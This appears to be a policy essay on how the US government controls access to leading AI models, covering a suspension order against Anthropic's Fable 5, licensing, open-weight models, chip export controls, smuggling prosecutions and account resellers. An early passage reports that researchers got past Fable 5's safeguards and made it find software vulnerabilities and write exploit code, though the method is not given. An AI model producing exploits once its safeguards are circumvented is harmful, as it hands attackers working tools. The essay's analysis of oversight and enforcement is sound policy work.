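| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |
| July 8 | The government clears GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |

The June 12 order barred all foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't check customers' nationality in real time, so every customer lost access.

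The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same. One of those models was Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot in China, which an American order could not switch off. If those tests are right, the shutdown denied attackers very little. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the government may have worried about what else the technique could make Fable 5 do.

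Anthropic then trained a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also refuses more harmless requests. The figure does not cover other ways around the safeguards. The company also promised the government early access to future models, quick warning of serious bypasses, and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

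OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the request of two White House offices, without a formal order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved the first 20 or so companies, while OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that OpenAI had told the government who was taking part. OpenAI added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

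### Whether this amounts to licensing

In August, Conner argued at length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government's steps together created a licence, though no single step did, because all other developers saw from the order against Anthropic what could happen to them. The sequence of events fits his argument. Within a month the government had withdrawn one company's models, agreed to their return after the company made new commitments, and decided when a second company could launch.

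It is less clear that the system will last. On September 29 six AI companies signed a one-page voluntary accord promising audits and outside evaluations, and the president called the approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The legal basis is also weak. A June article in Just Security argued that a mandatory permit would need either an existing statutory power or a new law, and that the courts would quickly stop one that had neither.

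The Commerce Department relied on export law. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that the department's directive required a licence to export the two models to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. But the weights stayed on the same servers, so the directive treats the use of a machine as an export, which is also the difficulty with the rule on rented chips. Rules on publishing weights would also face the unsettled question of whether weights count as speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections whatever the answer.

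Permission checks are harder to comply with when their thresholds are secret. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that export rules have long contained public thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while the government kept its testing methods classified. Developers can't design a model to fall just short of a secret threshold, but they also can't tell when they need permission. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a transparent process.

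The order worked immediately, whatever its legal merits. Anthropic has offices, staff and customers in the United States, and it could end access to both models everywhere because it had not given anyone else the weights. Very few companies can afford to train a leading model (Belfield put the number at five to ten), so a regulator knows whom to watch.

Washington has much less leverage over foreign developers. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two families of Chinese models. The framework also excludes open models.

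### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't see users' requests to the downloaded copies, cut off a user or add a new filter. Deleting the original file doesn't remove those copies. A licensing rule could therefore prevent publication but not undo it, and only if the regulator could enforce the rule against the developer.

The best open models don't need a large data centre to run. Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on July 16, 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. If each is stored in 4 bits, a common level of compression, the file is about 1,400 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 18 can hold the model. Renting 32, to leave memory for running it, would cost about $64 an hour at $2 per chip-hour. Those 32 chips are less than a twentieth of the 758 at which the US remote-access rule begins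 to apply.

For many purposes these models are already substitutes for closed ones. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM 5.3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that had earned Anthropic most of its growth. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, according to the newsletter article *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Moonshot chose the tests, so the count probably makes its model look better than it is. Even so, about a month after the US government withdrew Fable 5 as too dangerous for foreigners, a Chinese company announced a model that beat it on some of them.

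American regulators could still require tests before an American company publishes weights. An August article in Tech Policy Press argued that open developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks as closed ones do, though it opposed a ban. Another, in Just Security, warned that shutting down American open development would push universities, start-ups and foreign governments towards Chinese models. A testing requirement would be less likely than a ban to have that effect, but neither would affect what Moonshot publishes.

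Theft can have the same result as publication. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, and within about two weeks someone had posted them online. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company met the third of RAND's five security levels, the level likely to stop criminal groups and dishonest insiders. That assessment is now two years old, and Anthropic, for one, has since strengthened its protections. But a state that stole a leading model would have good reason to keep it secret, so the theft might let that state avoid every account check without helping anyone else.

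### How much time a refusal buys

The gap between open and closed models limits what a check on a closed model can achieve. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The difference was 8 points on its index of general capability, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI measured hacking ability separately in October. Its *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3, the strongest open model, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

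Even a permission check that never made a mistake would only delay access to a given level of AI ability. Someone refused a new closed model can get an open model of the same general ability about four months later, or one of the same hacking ability after six or seven months.

A lead of a few months can be valuable if defenders use it. The June 2 order set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs, and trusted partners with early access to a model can fix the flaws it finds before attackers have a similar model. But a 30-day review before release uses up some of that lead, because open developers keep working during it. The loss is smaller if they can only catch up by training on the model's answers, which they can't get until its release.

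The gap also matters less for tasks that open models already do well. Someone who wants help with a simple fraud doesn't need the latest model, so a permission check on that model does little to hinder them.

The gap seems to have widened since the summer. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported on November 27 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model. Part of that difference comes from a recent change in the tests. The article also forecast that the lag could reach nine months.

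### What scarce chips still prevent

Open weights let people run a finished model, but building the next one takes far more computing power. Supporters of chip controls argue that this need for computing power keeps outsiders behind even when nobody can control their use of existing models.

The best recent evidence comes from Moonshot, which rents much of its computing power abroad and usually releases a major model every six months. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that the company would expect to take 12 months or longer if it lost all access to overseas chips (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). The same person said that capacity available in China could not make up the shortfall and that the next flagship model, Kimi K4, might slip to mid-2027.

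Doubling the interval would not double the gap. Let g be how far behind the leaders a new open model is on the day it comes out, and let T be the number of months until the next one. The leaders keep improving in the meantime, so the average lag is

average lag = g + T ÷ 2

Lengthening the release interval T from 6 to 12 months adds three months to the average lag, and six months to the lag just before each new release. That would raise Epoch AI's four-month average to about seven months. Releases by other open developers would fill part of the interval, but some of those developers face the same shortage.

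The forecast comes from one unnamed person and assumes a total loss of access, but the US rule allows small rentals and lets operators apply for licences. Moonshot is already looking for computing power in Europe. Z.AI's next flagship, GLM-5.5, is also late, but it is a less clear example because the company's difficulties include better safeguards against distillation. In November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs like models three or four times as large. If that is right, better design is making up for some of the missing chips.

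### Chips made in China

Chinese companies could also train on chips that no American licence covers. Huawei's Ascend line is the main alternative to Nvidia. In September 2025 Huawei announced that its Ascend 950, due in 2026, would perform about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That is half as many as Nvidia's H100, which was introduced in 2022. The Ascend 960, due at the end of 2027, would roughly match the H100.

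Bloomberg reported the same month that Huawei aimed to produce up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026. A die is a single piece of silicon. Huawei's 910C chip combines two and reaches about 80% of an H100's peak speed. If all the dies went into 910Cs, they would make up to 800,000 chips, or roughly 640,000 H100-equivalents. That is about half of the 1.2 million that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies were renting abroad in November 2026. Shortages of fast memory could keep Huawei below its target.

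Developers also need more than peak speed. A large training run keeps thousands of chips working together for months, and frequent failures can make it impractical. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough capacity for training (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). He called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Huawei's systems can sustain long runs at close to Western performance. Zhipu (also called Z.AI) and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to adapt their software.

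Ascend chips are therefore a partial substitute today. A developer can run finished models on them and use them alongside Nvidia chips in training, but they have not yet replaced Nvidia's in the largest training runs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term, but that the move to domestic hardware could later leave China less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. Tighter checks now may make later ones less effective, because developers who would otherwise have rented Nvidia chips become Huawei customers.

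### Training spread over many small sites

A group without a large data centre could try to train a model on many small clusters, each below any reporting threshold. Ordinary training methods are impractical over the slow connections between sites. But newer methods let each site train alone for many steps and then send the others a compressed summary of its changes to the model, which an ordinary internet connection can carry.

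In early 2026 a project called Templar used such a method to train Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. A standard estimate of the computation needed is six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

That is somewhat more than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, and about a two-hundredth of Belfield's 10²⁶ threshold, which leading developers have since far exceeded. At this scale, distributed training lets people build modest models without anyone's approval, but most of them could get a better model by downloading Kimi K3. Distributed training would become a serious way round compute checks if it worked at a hundred times the scale. Belfield accepts that such progress would weaken the case for his proposals.

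### Withholding chips from states that don't take part

A developer licence in one country has little effect if companies can train in another. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states that don't accept international safeguards. Under the chip agreement, chip-producing states would refuse to export large quantities of advanced AI chips to any country unless an international AI agency had found that the country complied with the agency's safety rules. A country that later complied could buy them again.

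The agreement would need few members at first, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea hold the key positions in the supply chain. They would start with a registry of chips and their owners, based on reports from as few as six companies. They would then add audits and security features in the chips, and finally refuse to supply non-participants. Belfield argues that refusal would hurt quickly, because chips go out of date within a few years and a country can't rely on a stockpile. Members would also have a reason to stay, because they would lose their own supply if they left.

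He acknowledges that the plan would encourage smuggling, algorithms that need less computing power, and rival chip industries. In 2024 he could reply that smuggling was small and that an independent Chinese supply chain was years if not decades away. The later estimate that smuggled chips supply about a third of China's AI compute undermines his point about smuggling. Judging by Huawei's chips, an independent supply chain is also closer than his reply implies, though those chips remain several years behind Nvidia's.

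Governments that buy many chips but have no licensing system, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, might resent rules written by the sellers. China could see the agreement as another attempt to hold it back, although its terms would give China a way to regain access. The agreement would also depart from current American policy, under which the United States has approved large chip sales to China on commercial and security conditions without requiring China to license its developers.

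The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept many countries from building nuclear weapons, but India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, North Korea left, and all four are believed to have them. Similarly, an agreement on chips could make advanced computing power scarce and expensive for most countries that stayed outside it, but not for one that could make enough good chips of its own.

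## Finding and penalising those who bypass a check

A smuggler who has moved a chip to Shenzhen, or a reseller who has opened an account in a villager's name, has already bypassed the permission check. Governments and suppliers can then only try to find the people responsible and impose penalties that outweigh their gains.

Finding and penalising someone who bypasses a check takes several steps. Somebody has to notice a warning sign, such as an implausibly large order. Investigators then have to tie the bypass to a particular person or firm. After that, a court or regulator imposes a penalty, and suppliers stop selling to the offender. American radio inspectors could trace a transmitter with a direction-finding antenna, but investigators of chip smuggling have to follow goods and paperwork through several countries.

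### Megaspeed from 2024 to 2026

The criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, shows how long enforcement can take. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that the Commerce and Justice departments published a timeline of their inquiry in November 2026.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation after its monitoring for chip diversion picks up suspicious activity |
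| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| By June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list |
| During 2025 | Officials visit the company in Singapore and interview its chief executive. A criminal investigation follows, led by the Justice Department |
| November 23, 2026 | Commerce adds Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List |

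Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it complies with US export controls and that outside lawyers are conducting an internal investigation. *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* (Eastland and Diaz) reports that one of the other six companies is a Singapore unit of Alibaba. Alibaba denies ever diverting restricted chips.

Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed about 17 months before the government told other companies to stop. A company's private no-sell list binds only that company, and a distributor with Nvidia servers in stock may not know who is on it. The Entity List is public and applies to every exporter.

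The procedure for listing a company doesn't explain the delay. A committee from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury can add a company by majority vote, though removing one takes a unanimous vote, according to the Federal Register (2024). The committee doesn't need a conviction. In Megaspeed's case, BIS cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. Megaspeed had also known about the inquiry since officials visited it, so investigators didn't need to delay a public step to avoid alerting it.

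Publicity seems to have prompted the listing. About two weeks earlier, news broke that Nvidia's chief executive had had an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China, an accusation China calls groundless. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then publicly complained that Commerce had not acted. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Commerce had added nobody to the list since October 2025. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that Senator Pete Ricketts had proposed a bill that would force a decision on Megaspeed within 30 days.

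Exporters now need a licence to supply Megaspeed, which BIS will refuse by default. Shipments already in transit have a 30-day grace period, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that the listing does almost nothing, because it omits a footnote that extends such bans to foreign-made goods, while Nvidia's chips come mostly from Taiwan. BIS rejects this. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* points out that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, so McGuire's objection probably matters only for less powerful products.

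The listing is not a finding of guilt, and the criminal investigation continues. It also leaves Megaspeed with the chips it already has.

### Criminal cases

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men over the largest smuggling scheme to reach court so far. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their final user. A logistics firm allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Servers worth at least $510 million went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

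According to the indictment, the men filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers, non-working copies of the real ones, for an audit by the manufacturer. Before a later visit by the Commerce Department, surveillance cameras allegedly recorded two people using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummies. An inspector who only counts boxes and reads labels could miss such a fraud. A location check would probably catch it, unless someone had copied the real chips' keys.

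One of the three, a broker named Ting-Wei Sun, has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Another is a fugitive. The third is a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, which is not itself a defendant, according to its *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

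The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes an earlier case with the most complete set of guilty pleas. In October 2025, Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company admitted to smuggling, or trying to smuggle, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. They had received more than $50 million from China to help pay for the scheme. Agents seized over $50 million in chips and cash. Prosecutors say workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN".

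| Case | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hsu and Hao Global, Texas | At least $160 million, including failed attempts | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty and Hsu faced up to 10 years. Two other men pleaded not guilty |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100 chips shipped, two further shipments stopped | Prosecutors charged four people in November 2025 |
| Super Micro servers, New York | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million diverted | One guilty plea, one man charged, one fugitive |
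| Earthmade Computer, California | More than $300 million | Prosecutors charged the owner in September 2026 |

These amounts are allegations, except where defendants have admitted them. The Earthmade case also shows that penalties can come late. Police arrested the owner on October 1, 2026, over shipments made in 2023 and 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. If the charges are true, the chips had been in use in China for about two years or more by then.

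Actual sentences can be much shorter than the maximum. Conspiring to violate export law carries up to 20 years in prison, but Clough (2026), in *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*, reports that a California court sentenced one offender to a year and a day. One case doesn't establish a pattern, but smugglers will pay more attention to sentences like this one than to the maximum.

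### When a bypass pays

Suppose that someone is purely interested in profit. Let G be the expected gain from a bypass, C its cost, p the probability of a penalty, and F the size of the penalty in money. The bypass pays if

G > C + p × F

If the gain is $1 million, the penalty is $10 million and there are no other costs, the two sides are equal at p = 0.1. The smuggler should go ahead if the chance of punishment is below 10% and stop if it is higher. Small changes to the example move this break-even point:

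| Change to the example | Chance of punishment at which the bypass stops paying |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Forged papers and middlemen cost $200,000 | 8% |
| The authorities also confiscate the $1 million | 9.1% |
| The penalty comes two years later, and the smuggler discounts future losses by 20% a year | 14.4% |
| Only a front company with $500,000 pays | None, since the bypass pays even if punishment is certain |

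The real probability is unknown, but the cases above allow a rough estimate. The three that prosecutors valued in dollars total between $970 million and about $3 billion, depending on how much of the $2.5 billion in servers went to China. Tavenner's figure of more than 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025, at the $36,000 to $50,000 each implied by CNAS's numbers, comes to at least $16 billion to $23 billion. Charges have covered around 4% to 18% of the smuggling by value. That range includes the break-even point in the example, so it is hard to tell whether smuggling pays on average. The true share could be lower, since some charges will fail and some of the shipments date from 2023, or higher, since investigators are still working on recent schemes.

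A smuggler's risk of being punished at least once grows with each shipment. If each shipment independently has a 10% chance of leading to punishment, someone who sends ten has about a 65% chance of being punished. The Florida group allegedly got two shipments through before law enforcement stopped the next two, according to Fortune (2025).

Raising p takes investigators, and CSIS argued in 2025 that BIS lacks the staff, tools and reach to follow chips through complex supply chains. Congress gave the bureau $191 million for licensing and enforcement in the 2024 fiscal year, less than 8% of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case. CSIS recommends hiring more investigators and stationing some with governments in places where smugglers redirect shipments. It also recommends better analysis of trade data and joint investigations with customs authorities in countries such as Malaysia and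 the United Arab Emirates. Other governments can prosecute too, as Taiwan did in September 2026 when it indicted nine people over exports of Nvidia's B300 chips to China.

### People a penalty doesn't reach

The probability of a penalty is the product of three others: that someone detects the bypass, that investigators identify the person behind it, and that they can arrest or fine that person. If these are 60%, 50% and 30%, the probability of a penalty is 9%, which is below the break-even point even though investigators detect most schemes. The last probability can be close to zero for an organiser in China, because China doesn't extradite people to the United States for breaking American export rules.

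Front companies mainly reduce the chance that buyers are identified. In the Florida case, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that the buyers used a company called Janford Realtor that never took part in any real estate transactions. Two people charged in California in 2025 had founded their company shortly after BIS began requiring licences for the chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese Nationals Used US Firm to Illegally Export Chip Tech to China* (2025). A company like that has no reputation or long-term business to lose, and its owners can replace it for a few thousand dollars, so blacklisting it after the chips have gone does little to penalise them.

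A state weighs penalties differently from a smuggler. The indictment in the Earthmade case alleges that the Chinese government was among the buyers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). A government that wants chips for its military may pay far above the market price and can offer to cover an intermediary's losses. Penalties can still raise the price it pays and reduce the number of people willing to help.

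American policy also affects the gain. The Wire China reports that on the day the Justice Department announced the Hsu case, the government said it would allow sales to China of the H200, one of the chips in the case. Legal sales make it harder to argue that smuggling the same chip is a grave threat, but they reduce what a buyer will pay a smuggler. If the gain in the example fell from $1 million to $500,000, a 5% chance of punishment would be enough to deter the offence.

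### Suppliers and informants

Large suppliers are much easier to penalise than smugglers, whose front companies would close rather than pay a fine. Large suppliers have known addresses, assets in the United States and years of future sales to protect. In 2023 the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay BIS $300 million for selling drives to Huawei without a licence.

Deciding what a supplier should have known is difficult. Bessent asked whether Nvidia knew its client and made a serious effort to avoid selling to shell companies. If the law punishes only actual knowledge, a supplier is safer not asking. Punishing every diverted chip would mean the same penalty for a supplier that made no inquiries and one that made honest inquiries but was fooled by a warehouse full of convincing dummies. Penalties for failing to carry out specific checks avoid both problems, but a supplier can then follow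 the list mechanically and ignore an obvious warning that isn't on it.

An informant could expose a scheme that passes every check. Dozens of people may know about a large one, including warehouse workers, drivers, bookkeepers and the staff who repack the servers. In 2025 senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, under which BIS would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines it collected as a result of their information.

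Rewards for informants could be large. BIS can impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of a transaction. The Earthmade indictment mentions one order of 27 servers for about $7.6 million, so the maximum fine would be about $15 million and the informant's reward $1.5 million to $4.6 million. That is many years' pay for a warehouse worker in Kuala Lumpur. But a share of the fine is worth nothing if the offender is a company with no assets, so these rewards work best against solvent firms. Paying informants from seized chips or a fixed fund would help when the offender can't pay. Rewards also attract false reports, for example from competitors, which take up investigators' time.

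### Resellers of model access

Resellers of accounts are even easier to replace than chip smugglers, since they need only a server and a supply of logins. Dagher, Xiao and Feldman argued in Lawfare in November 2026 that the US government already has the tools to go after them. By their account, the resellers advertise on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram, and take payment through WeChat or Alipay. GitHub's American owner could remove the advertisements there, but the payments are in yuan and mostly stay within China, where American sanctions have little effect.

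Just Security proposes that the government put pressure in stages on those responsible for distillation. It would start with the Entity List, then create a new sanctions programme under emergency economic powers and add investment restrictions. Such sanctions can freeze assets in the United States and bar Americans from doing business with the target. They would harm a large Chinese laboratory with foreign customers and investors far more than a reseller with a rented room in Beijing, and the laboratory can't simply reopen under another name.

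Before imposing penalties, the government would have to show that the laboratory was behind the accounts, and much of the evidence is in private companies' logs. It would also have to decide what is illegal. Lawfare describes reselling access to China as illegal, but the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* points out that a Chinese company on the Pentagon's military list can lawfully use American models through a subsidiary in Singapore. OpenAI and Google have reportedly served such subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Penalising a small reseller would do little to limit China's access while its customers' larger competitors can buy the same service legally.

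Payment companies could block some of the cards that resellers use to buy subscriptions. *US enlists private firms to cut scammers off from victims' cash* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a similar arrangement that the US government recently set up against online fraud. The government's Threat Disruption Center passes information quickly between investigators and companies. The companies can pause payments, take down websites and ban accounts under their own terms of service, while the government handles prosecutions and seizures.

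Such a centre could also let AI companies share lists of relay addresses, payment cards and identity documents that appear in abusive accounts. A reseller that Anthropic had banned would then have more trouble opening accounts with OpenAI. Fraud victims have a reason to complain, but both sides of an account sale usually want it to go through, so the companies would have to find most cases themselves.

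### Wrongful refusals

A shared list also spreads mistakes. Suppose that 1,000 of a million accounts belong to resellers, and that a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. It will flag 900 resellers and 4,995 legitimate users, so about 85% of the accounts on the list will belong to legitimate users. They can go to a competitor if only one company uses the list, but they lose access to every leading closed model if all the leading companies use it.

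Banks have long had a similar problem, because they may face a large fine for failing to stop a prohibited payment but usually pay nothing for wrongly closing a customer's account. They therefore have reason to refuse doubtful cases. The Freedom Frequency describes how criminals exploited these incentives in 2026 by sending the digital bank Revolut a forged investigation order from a genuine Italian government email address. They obtained passport images, selfies and transaction histories for about 680 customers. Revolut could have faced fines in the millions for refusing a real order, and had no duty to find out who had sent this one. A centre that collects identity documents from AI companies would be vulnerable to the same trick.

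In *Recommendations for a Task Force on Payment Scams*, Singleton (2026) makes related objections to current plans against payment fraud. She warns against blaming banks and payment services that are not at fault, wants data sharing with the police to respect constitutional privacy rights, and prefers existing laws and institutions to new agencies. Her warning about blame also applies to AI suppliers, because a company that fears liability for every misuse will turn away customers from Malaysia or Singapore whom it can't easily investigate. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), the June order against Anthropic had an even wider effect, because its ban on foreign nationals became a shutdown for everyone.

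The European Parliament has asked the EU's anti-money-laundering authority to introduce verification before banks freeze accounts, redress for people wrongly affected and guaranteed access to basic banking. A shared list of AI accounts could work in a similar way. Each company would check the evidence before acting on another company's entry, entries would expire unless someone renewed them, and anyone who won an appeal at one company would be removed from the list for all of them. Some resellers would also win appeals, but regaining one account would help them very little, whereas a small business that loses its only access to a model may lose its customers.
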